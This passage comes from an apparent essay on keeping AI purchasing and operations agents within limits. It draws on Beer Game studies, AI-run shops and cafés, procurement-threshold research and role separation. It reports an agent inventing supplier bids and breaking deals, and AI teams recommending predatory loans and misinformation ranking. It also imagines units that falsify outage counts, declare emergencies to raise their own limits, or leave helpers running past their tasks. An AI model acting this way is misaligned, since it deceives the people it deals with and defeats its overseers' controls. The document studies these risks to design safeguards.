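Staged attacks provide evidence sooner. If hired testers break in on 12 of 20 attempts before the firm adopts a measure and on 4 of 20 afterwards, the managers have some evidence within weeks that the measure helps. The testers should choose their own methods and not warn the unit, which could otherwise prepare for the test instead of for real intruders. The results apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried and don't show how often real attackers will come. The managers still have to estimate that before deciding whether the measure is worth $3,000.

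## Experiments with AI purchasing agents

Purchasing is easier to test than security because researchers can give different buyers the same customers and compare what each one spends. Most of the evidence comes from the Beer Game, the supply-chain simulation in which Long and colleagues had language models place the orders. A few companies have also let AI agents stock real shops.

### The Beer Game

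Jay Forrester devised the game in the 1950s to explain puzzling production swings at General Electric, according to *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a 2025 article by Long's group. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next player in the chain, and the factory decides how many to make. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another. In the version Long and colleagues gave their agents, a player pays $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1 for each case it owes a buyer. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive.

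The delivery delay leads players to order too much. Suppose a retailer is 12 cases short and orders 12. Nothing has arrived a week later, so it orders another 12, and it does the same the week after. It then receives 36 cases. Customers in the standard game buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that, so the players cause nearly all the instability.

Long and colleagues used 20-week games to compare average costs and 25-week games to study reliability, because problems have more time to build up in a longer game. They repeated the 25-week game 30 times for each setup, with the same customers and instructions. They also had results from 12 games played by more than 100 Georgia Tech students, in teams of four to eight.

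In the latest version of the study, AI agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with the students. In the 2025 article, the best result was a 67% cut, by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Both figures are relative to the students' average cost of $3,207 in the 20-week game. That average excludes one team that ran up $208,920, but a few of the remaining eleven also did very badly, and the median of the eleven was only $1,735. Compared with that median, the savings are 62% instead of 80%, and 39% instead of 67%. Without any help, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 and Llama 4 Maverick $2,080, which are below the students' average cost but above their median.

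### Sharing demand and capping spending

The researchers tried two measures, one resembling a demand signal and the other a budget. In the first, a separate "orchestrator" agent told every player what customers had bought that week but made no decisions for the players. In the second, each agent could spend at most twice total customer demand over the whole game. Customers buy 144 cases in 20 weeks, so the cap is 288 cases if a case costs one unit of budget.

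| Average cost, 20 weeks | No help | Current demand shared | Spending cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | $1,608 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | $1,235 | $1,063 |
| Qwen | $728 | $678 | $708 | $652 |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | $4,351 | Not listed |

Sharing current demand lowered costs by 7% for Qwen, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama and 38% for GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four. Lee and colleagues proposed this remedy in 1997 for honest but distorted orders. When the orchestrator added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its variability, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracted them. Information about stock and orders in transit helped little, and often made the swings in orders worse.

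The cap cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama. For Qwen, the paper gives two figures, 3% and 22%. The smaller one matches the 20-week costs in the table, and the larger one comes from the 25-week game, which gives an agent more time to run into problems. The two figures may also describe different models, because the text attributes both to Qwen-3 4B, while the appendix labels the 20-week results Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

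A cap helps because an agent that has run short tends to place a huge order, which its supplier then mistakes for real demand. It is fairly crude because it limits the total but not the timing, so an agent could still use most of its allowance in one bad week. Long and colleagues also set the cap knowing in advance how much customers would buy. They acknowledge that real demand is uncertain, and that a loose cap protects little while a tight one stops an agent from responding to a real surge. For GPT-5 mini, sharing demand data on top of the cap saved less than 1% more, which suggests that the two measures largely prevented the same mistakes.

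Some of the agents adopted something like a satisficing target, though no one had given them one. Long and colleagues reported in 2025 that the newer models often followed an "order-up-to" rule, in which they chose a stock level and ordered just enough to reach it. Older models often couldn't give a coherent reason for their orders.

The wording of the objective also affected costs, more than the researchers acknowledge. Replacing "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% and GPT-4.1 mini's by 33%. The researchers call the effect on advanced models negligible, but in their results GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, while Llama's fell by 15%. A manager who rewrites a unit's mandate for clarity should probably test the new version before relying on it.

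### Agent bullwhip

Average costs can obscure a few very expensive runs. In the 25-week game, GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. Llama averaged $4,026, and its worst run cost $8,912. The runs differed only in the agents' choices.

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues define *agent bullwhip* by comparing the same week across repeated games. Let $q_{k,t}^{(r)}$ be the order that the player at position $k$ places in week $t$ of run $r$, with the retailer at position 1 and the factory at position 4. The variance across runs is

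$$\sigma_{k,t}^2 = \mathrm{Var}_r\big(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\big).$$

Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one position to the next in the same week, or from one week to the next at the same position. With Qwen-3 4B, the variance grew in both ways. By week 15, orders differed far more between runs at the factory than at the retailer, where they barely differed. The pattern remained when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it.

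A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 answers per order and then with 100, but the orders remained about as erratic. Taking the median answer gave similar results. Voting removes random errors, but these agents' method was itself faulty. They overreacted to backlogs and neglected beer already on its way, and repeated answers mostly contained the same mistakes.

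Voting would be an incomplete remedy even if it did remove most of the randomness, because the chain amplifies what is left. The study includes a simplified mathematical model in which each player forecasts demand, putting weight $\lambda$ on the latest order it has received, and aims to hold $\theta$ weeks' worth of that forecast. Each player's target also contains a random error with variance $\sigma_j^2$. With fixed delivery times, and with negative orders allowed to keep the algebra manageable, the variance due to the agents' own errors at position $k$ is at least

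$$2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2\,\Gamma^{\,k-j}, \qquad \Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}.$$

With $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, $\Gamma$ is 2.6. If every player's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the retailer's orders have an error variance of $2\sigma^2$, and the factory's orders have an error variance of at least $2(1 + 2.6 + 6.76 + 17.58)\sigma^2$, or about $56\sigma^2$. If voting removed nine tenths of the variance at every position, the factory's minimum would still be $5.6\sigma^2$, almost three times the retailer's variance without voting.

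Under the acquisition rule, a procurement unit that buys only what other agents request could still buy erratically, because their requests are erratic. The damage should be smaller in a short chain, and smaller still if each request includes the original figure.

### Training on one's own costs

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B to play the game. In each round of training, the model played a group of simulated games, and the training made decisions more likely if they led to lower costs than comparable decisions in the other games. Weekly demand in these games was random, and its average varied between games. They then tested the model on the standard demand pattern of 4 cases followed by 8.

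| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Untrained, with spending cap | About $1,240 | 12% | About $1,570 |
| Trained on pooled experience | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

In the successful version, a single model learned from all four positions, and a copy of it then played each position using only local information. It never ordered 100 or more cases in a week, although it had no cap. The researchers also trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone. These models did worse than the untrained model, and their orders remained unstable.

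The paper describes its method as training with system-level rewards, but its main results use a reward based only on the agent's own costs from the week of each decision onward. The researchers tried several rewards, including some based on the whole chain's costs, and this one performed best. The $952 result therefore shows the benefit of pooling experience, but is little evidence that agents do better when rewarded for the parent objective, here the cost to the whole chain. A model that has played the wholesaler may have learned how a panicked retailer affects a wholesaler. The shared model probably also had more decisions to learn from than any of the four separate models, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

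The failure of separate training still suggests a risk for the delivery firm. A procurement agent trained only on procurement's costs may get better at its own job in ways that make everyone else's harder.

### Other supply-chain studies

*Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also tested language models in the Beer Game, and its results support a similar warning. The researchers repeated each 20-week game 32 times. Customers bought a random number of cases between 0 and 8, and each agent had to minimize its own cost. The study compared two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with two stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. When a DeepSeek chain was given one stronger agent upstream, that agent's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. Total cost was lowest when all four agents were strong and could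 see one another's stock.

The bullwhip effect appeared in every team. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), the longer version of the study, reports that order variance rose by 74% to 82% along the chain, even though the pattern of demand was known and didn't change. The agents gave too little weight to orders they had already placed, the same fault that Long and colleagues found. The acquisition rule prevents this fault.

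Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple formula that tracks recent demand and subtracts stock and incoming deliveries. It produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect, which they treat as a shortcoming because they wanted a simulation that behaves like people. A firm that only wants steady orders might reasonably prefer the formula and keep the language model for choosing suppliers and handling exceptions.

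Showing the agents one another's stock and backlogs lowered the average variance of orders by 31% to 56%, depending on the model. Much of the reduction came from preventing extreme runs. For GPT-5, the average fell by 56% but the median by only 14%. Long and colleagues found that similar information did little good and often did harm. The two groups used different models and customers, and one measured the variance of orders while the other mostly measured cost, so their results may not conflict. Still, a firm can't assume that sharing stock information will help its own agents.

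In a second paper from the same group, *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues found that adding a more capable model to a chain of Llama agents improved both stability and total performance, which complicates the result about the single strong agent. Sharing information among only some of the firms also worked about as well as sharing it with all of them. Whether one better buyer helps the whole chain seems to depend on its position and the information it has.

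### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an AI purchasing agent in a real business rather than a simulation in 2025. With Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

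Claudius had the shop's real objective, to make a profit, along with a loose quota. According to the instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in his post on the project, the storage space held about 30 of each product and the agent was not to place orders "excessively larger than this". It did reasonably well on ordinary goods, reordering when stock ran low, but it handled prices badly. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

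As with Britain's protective equipment, a demand signal alone would have allowed these purchases. Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free items. When one customer pointed out that nearly all of Claudius's customers qualified for the 25% employee discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The shop did much better in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. It could also now see what it had paid for each item, and collect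 a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic made many changes at once, and its employees were tiring of trying to trick the shop, so no one can say how much each change contributed.

The manager agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash, was less successful. It was responsible for setting targets and approving financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But although Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour's management.

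Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic suggests is why they missed the same problems. When an employee proposed fixing a price now for onions to be delivered in January, both agents were enthusiastic, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. A reviewer built on a different model might have done better, though Anthropic didn't test one. A rule in the checkout software against selling below cost would also have been harder to get around than either agent.

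In the second phase, Claudius could not pay for anything itself. Anthropic withheld the payment system so that a person would check every purchase first. The improved results therefore come from an agent whose purchases needed human approval.

### Shops with fewer checks

Andon Labs has since given its agents more freedom. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent running on Claude has a company credit card and $100,000. Andon Labs also signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent totals $270,000, so the shop has to earn most of it.

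In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, where people make the coffee and an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, hires staff and orders supplies. Mona's purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*. Willison's post *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches when fresh ones kept spoiling. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

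The café had taken in more than $5,700 by the time the Associated Press reported on it in May. According to The Durango Herald's copy of the report, less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on setting up. A budget would eventually have stopped Mona from buying eggs, but only after the café had run out of money for coffee. The baristas could have stopped the order at once because they knew what was in the kitchen. A few thousand napkins may be a sensible bulk purchase, but the eggs fail the first question of a justification requirement because the café couldn't use them.

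### Mistakes and motives

Nothing in these experiments rewarded an agent for what it held, so the 3,000 gloves were an error rather than hoarding. In the Beer Game, every spare case cost its holder $0.50 a week, so an agent that over-ordered was failing by its own measure. Claudius lost money on its cubes. A more capable model should make fewer such errors, but a procurement unit that gains from each purchase might become better at accumulating as it becomes more capable.

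Andon Labs had several models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and told each to make more money than the others. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182 after inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. This suggests that a capable agent with a single number to raise may disregard other people's interests to raise it, although it isn't a case of a means replacing an end, since making money was the assigned goal.

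The spending cap looks much weaker against an agent that gains by holding stock. In the 25-week game, the cap would let each player buy 368 cases of beer when customers want 184, so such an agent could buy 184 extra cases without breaking any rule. Researchers could test this by paying one player $0.50 a week for each case in stock, charging the cost to the rest of the chain, and checking which limits still prevent overbuying.

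## How units can stay within their limits and still accumulate

Capping one resource leaves a unit free to collect others. If the managers limit the procurement unit to $2,400 a month and 60 credits in stock, it can still gather passwords to suppliers' systems, records of what every task uses, and promises of priority in the next shortage. These all make the unit more powerful but don't appear in its accounts.

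### Substituting one resource for another

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described a similar effect in 1962. American regulators commonly limited a utility's profit to a set percentage of the capital it had invested. Suppose the limit is 8% and capital costs the company 6%. Every extra dollar of equipment then lets the company keep another two cents a year, so it has a reason to build a new power station even where burning more fuel in an old one would be cheaper. Later studies of real utilities found mixed evidence for the effect, so it is less clear how large the incentive is in practice.

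A unit can also gain influence as others come to depend on it. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier described the factories of a state tobacco monopoly, where rules settled almost everything except what happened when a machine broke down. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and the blueprints and maintenance instructions had disappeared from the factories. These workers had far more influence than their formal position gave them, because everyone else's work depended on what they alone knew. Crozier studied only a few factories, but a reliability unit could easily reach the same position. If it is the only agent that can restart the route planner, managers can't credibly threaten to let its mandate lapse, even if it has never exceeded a budget.

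The managers can put an internal price on things that are otherwise free. If each administrator account costs a unit $50 a month from its budget, the unit has a reason to give back the ones it doesn't use. Dependence is harder to price, but the managers can measure it by having another agent do the unit's work for a day, using only the written instructions. If the replacement needs two hours to take over in January and three days in June, the firm has become more dependent on the unit.

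### Purchases just below a threshold

Approval thresholds give buyers a reason to keep each purchase small. In 2006 the Czech Republic let public bodies invite five firms of their choice to bid for smaller contracts, instead of opening the competition to everyone. Officials' own estimates of a contract's value determined which procedure they had to follow. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then clustered just below the new thresholds. In the narrow band closest to the limit, the number of contracts rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. About 11% of all contracts under the simpler procedure appeared to have manipulated values. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to a firm that could hide its owners.

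Officials can get below a threshold by lowering a contract's estimated value or by splitting the purchase into smaller contracts. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, give the example of a Colombian official who needs something worth $7,250 when the threshold is $7,112. She can write down $6,900, or buy it in two parts at $4,000 each. Only splitting adds to the number of contracts, so the two methods leave different patterns in the records. In more than 120,000 Colombian contracts from 2018 to 2024, officials mostly lowered the estimate at the smaller of two thresholds, while splitting seemed more common at the larger one. The final price can still exceed the official's estimate, as it did for 13% of the contracts under the simplest procedure.

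The clustering isn't always harmful. Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no bad effects around the smaller threshold. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found strong clustering below a US federal threshold that rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011, and several signs that splitting wasn't the cause. Contracts under the stricter rules turned out worse, with more delays and cost overruns. Using a model, Carril estimates that complying with the rules costs about $12,800 per contract and suggests a threshold of $345,000. But Carril also estimates that officials who shared the government's aims handled 82% of the purchases. The delivery firm can't assume that a unit that gains from every purchase shares the firm's aims, so it has reason to set a lower threshold.

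Splitting is a problem for software that checks one purchase at a time. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases each pass the per-purchase check but together exceed the daily limit. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking agents' transactions, illustrates the usual remedy with a purchasing agent that may spend $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month.

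The remedy depends on how the software defines a month. If it uses calendar months, the agent can spend $25,000 on 31 January and another $25,000 the next day. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals that include money the agent has reserved but not yet paid. Each total covers only one agent, so the delivery firm should also add up purchases by purpose across all its units. Otherwise, three units could each buy a third of the same thing.

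A limit can also fail because the unit checks it too early. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is allowed to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates over several days, its owner corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A unit can also add items to an order after a manager has approved it. The firm should check the final order against the current limit immediately before committing to it.

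### Emergencies that become routine

The reliability unit can't wait for a monthly review while the route planner is down, so its limits need an emergency exception. AESP suggests having an emergency policy alongside the everyday one, and approves a payment if any one of an agent's policies permits it. If the everyday policy allows $500 and the emergency policy $5,000, a unit that can declare an emergency can raise its own limit to $5,000.

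Governments also find emergency powers hard to give up. France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. The emergency ended two years later, but only after a new law had added weaker versions of several emergency powers, including police searches of homes, to ordinary law. These new powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and made them permanent in 2021.

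An exception can become normal even if nobody wants more power. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the rocket boosters, and the design didn't allow for such damage. Each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to accept the damage on the next flight. Similarly, a reliability unit that skips a security scan during an outage without harm may treat the scan as optional next time.

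European Union procurement law lets a public body skip the usual competition when a purchase is extremely urgent, but not if the body caused the urgency or could have foreseen the events behind it. Under a similar rule, a reliability unit that put off an upgrade all year couldn't buy the parts as an emergency in December. Someone outside the unit should also confirm the emergency within a day, and the unit should return whatever it rented for the emergency when it is over.

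Managers can watch how often the unit uses the emergency exception. If real emergencies happen independently and average two a year, a year with six or more should occur less than 2% of the time. If the unit reports six in one year, then either emergencies have probably become more common or the unit has changed what it counts as an emergency.

### Helpers that outlast the task

A unit may create helper agents to do part of its work. Armstrong's satisficer might create one that maximizes, but even a modest helper can cause trouble if nobody stops it. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents that work together, takes a helper's budget out of its parent's, as under Ye and Tan's conservation rule. It also doesn't allow a helper unlimited use of anything that is limited for the parent. But a helper given $50 to watch suppliers' prices in March could still be watching them in December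 if it spends slowly.

Forgotten helpers build up even when most helpers stop on time. In a steady state, the number running equals the rate at which they start times how long they last. If the procurement unit creates ten helpers a month and forgets one of them, and a forgotten helper runs for 20 months before someone notices, the firm will have 20 forgotten helpers running at any time. Each may request compute, and the acquisition rule will count those requests as demand.

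Human organizations also outlive their tasks, sometimes with good results. President Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which American doctors began giving widely in 1955. By 1958 the charity had largely achieved its original purpose but still had a national network of volunteers, and that year it turned to birth defects. It announced the change, and donors who disagreed could stop giving, whereas a helper that finds itself a new purpose may not tell anyone.

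Under American agency law, someone who has stopped representing a firm can sometimes still commit it to a deal if the other party reasonably believes that they still represent it. Courts have not settled how far such rules apply to software. But a supplier that has taken orders from an AI procurement agent for months might well argue that the firm must pay for an order placed after the agent's authority ended, so managers should tell suppliers when that authority ends.

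The firm can also keep a register of helpers and give each one an end date no later than its parent's. The helper should inherit every limit on its parent, including budget, quotas and targets, and return any unspent money. If the unit still needs the helper after that date, it can make another request, which managers should treat as a new decision so that renewal doesn't become routine.

### Units that supply their own measurements

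The five bounds depend on numbers, such as the stock of credits, the minutes of downtime and the count of threats. A unit that produces these numbers can stay within its limits by changing the record.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings, and later paid them for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The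 experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them the delivery firm most needs to copy.

A count can become misleading even if nobody falsifies it. Kurady and colleagues describe an imaginary insurer whose rules require a senior person to review any application with three or more problems. One application has four. An agent that tidies the data finds that two addresses are the same property, which leaves three problems. Another agent removes a past loss as a duplicate, and a third decides that a discrepancy in floor area is too small to matter. The final check counts one problem and doesn't refer the application. Any one of these steps alone would have left three problems and triggered the review, so checking each step separately wouldn't show that together they prevent it.

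The reliability unit could reduce its count of outages in the same way, by merging two, relabeling a third as planned maintenance and dismissing a fourth as too short. Kurady and colleagues recommend recalculating such counts from the original records. The delivery firm's separate monitoring system would hold those records, but the firm also needs a definition of "outage" that the reliability unit can't edit. If the managers accept a correction, they should keep both the original and corrected counts so they can see how many outages the corrections have removed over the year.

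### When units create work for each other

Two units can each obey all these rules and still keep creating work for each other. The security unit asks the reliability unit for replicas so its scanners keep running if a server fails. The reliability unit can't use a new replica until the security unit has scanned it, and more scanning requires more scanners. Every request comes from another unit, has a sensible reason and fits within a budget.

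Suppose that people outside the two units request $d$ jobs a month, and that each job, whichever unit does it, creates an average of $g$ further jobs for the other. The original jobs create $gd$ more, which create $g^2d$ more, and so on. If $g$ is less than 1, the total is

$$d + gd + g^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-g}.$$

With 100 outside jobs a month, the totals are as follows.

| Further jobs per job ($g$) | Total jobs | Jobs the units create for each other |
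|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 9,900 |

As $g$ approaches 1, the total grows without limit. The same increase in $g$ also adds far more jobs when $g$ is already high. An increase of 0.05 adds 22 jobs when $g$ starts at 0.5 and 1,000 when it starts at 0.9.

Separate caps may not catch this. If all 100 outside jobs go to the security unit and $g$ is 0.9, that unit does about 526 jobs in total and the reliability unit about 474, both within a cap of 600. Each unit could also support the other's renewal by truthfully saying that it relies on the other's work.

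In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief began using the same kind of calculation to study whole economies. Making steel requires coal, and mining coal requires steel, so an economy has to produce more of both than its final customers buy. Let $x$ be a list of total outputs, $d$ a list of what final customers want, and $A$ a table showing how much of each product goes into making each of the others. Then

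$$x = Ax + d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = (I-A)^{-1}d,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For the two units,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & g \\ g & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and adding their outputs gives $d/(1-g)$ again. In Leontief's model, if $g$ reached 1, the two industries would use up everything they made and have nothing left to sell.

Circular demand isn't wasteful in itself, because a coal mine needs steel. But technology largely determines how much steel a mine needs, whereas the security unit decides how many scans a replica needs and the reliability unit decides how many replicas a scanner needs. Each unit can increase the other's work, and some of that added work creates new demand for the first unit.

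National accountants avoid a similar kind of double counting when they measure an economy's output. They count the loaf of bread that a customer buys, but not the flour and wheat that went into it. The managers should likewise count only requests from outside the loop in the acquisition rule's $R$. If 100 jobs are requested from outside, $R$ then stays at 100 however many requests the units send each other. Including internal requests would make $R$ rise each time they went around the loop, and the rule would eventually permit enough compute for 1,000 jobs. Outside requests for deliveries come from customers, and those for security come from the independent assessor, acting on behalf of the customers whose records need protection.

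The units need to do some work for each other, so the managers could allow, for example, 1.5 jobs in total for every outside job. To enforce this, each outside request needs a fixed allowance that every later job in the chain draws on, as Concordat's helpers draw on their parent's budget. Labelling each job with the customer request that led to it isn't enough, because all 1,000 jobs in the table can be traced back to the original 100. If a request's allowance runs out, the managers can look for the cause. They might find that the security unit scans ten identical replicas separately when it could scan the master copy once. If fixing that lowers $g$ from 0.9 to 0.5, the total falls from 1,000 jobs to 200. If a customer cancels a request, its allowance disappears, so the units can't use it to keep working for each other.

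### Do bounded units make a bounded organization?

Limiting each unit's spending also limits their total spending. If three units can each spend at most $3,000 a month, together they can spend at most $9,000. The managers also want the firm to treat its customers honestly, but limits on each unit don't ensure this in the same way. Each unit might do its own part acceptably while the firm as a whole does something that a single agent with the whole job would have refused to do.

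*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents in 12 scenarios. In ten, a consultancy had to advise a client on a problem such as increasing a bank's profits, and each of these scenarios was based on conduct that an American regulator had taken action against. The other two were software projects to build a news recommender, using data in which false stories attracted more views, and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The teams and the single agents used the same model, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the main experiment.

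On average, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. The consultancy's ethics score was based on the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. In the bank loan scenario, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent declined to target the most profitable borrowers because it considered this predatory. The team proposed to find customers in poor areas and offer them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

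Single agents also refused the work more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Another language model did most of the grading. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them, and they too found the teams' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

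Shen and colleagues identify two causes from the transcripts. When a manager agent divided up a task, it often left out the ethical constraints, and an agent assigned only a financial projection didn't consider who would be harmed. Some agents did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped including them. Reviewers generally just ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one run of the news project, an agent that had designed a balanced ranking system itself approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation.

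The results depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and hospital scenarios but stayed about the same for the news recommender. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, although single GPT-4.1 agents already scored poorly on ethics. Changing the team's size and structure made little difference in 90 sampled consultancies. The study doesn't test the five bounds, because none of the agents had a mandate to accumulate anything. But it suggests that the delivery firm should write the parent objective's constraints into every unit's instructions, and test the units together as well as separately.

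### Separating the roles

Most of the failures described here happen more easily when one agent holds two roles that should be separate. The four roles are the requester, which asks for something; the unit, which supplies it; the meter, which records what happened; and the authorizer, which sets the limits.

| Roles held by one agent | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Requester and unit | Create demand for its own work, as some doctors do |
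| Unit and meter | Remove its own outages from the record |
| Unit and authorizer | Raise its own budget and renew its own mandate |
| Requester and authorizer | Approve its own inflated request |
| Meter and authorizer | Make its past decisions look better than they were |

The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 because it let a trader keep the records used to check his trading. Nick Leeson traded for the bank in Singapore and also ran the office that processed and recorded the trades. He hid his losses in an unused error account until they reached about £830 million, more than the bank could pay.

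Separation can also divide a single role. Provable Compliance lets an organization require two approvers for a payment, and both must approve exactly the same transaction. This prevents a unit from getting a payment approved by showing one approver a smaller version of the order. But a second approver doubles the work of approval, so the organization should reserve this rule for decisions that are large or hard to reverse.

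All this assumes that the agents in different roles make different mistakes. If all four are copies of one model, separating the roles still removes some conflicts of interest, because a metering agent that gains nothing from purchases has less reason to hide them. But it does much less to catch a misunderstanding that the copies share. Suppose three agents check a bad request and each misses it 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 times. If half of each agent's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss it about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

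Using different models helps, but it may not make their errors independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another. When the researchers ran every version on a million test cases, versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have by chance, partly because some cases were difficult for everyone. Different language models have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share more errors than the students' programs did.

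The meter can be ordinary software instead of a language model. Such software can add up invoices and log outages, and a persuasive argument from the procurement unit has no effect on it. For roles that require judgement, the managers can test how much the agents' errors overlap by submitting 200 requests known to be bad. If each of three checkers misses 20 of them and their errors are independent, all three will rarely miss the same request. If all three miss the same 12, the second and third checkers add little protection, and a human should review the most important requests.
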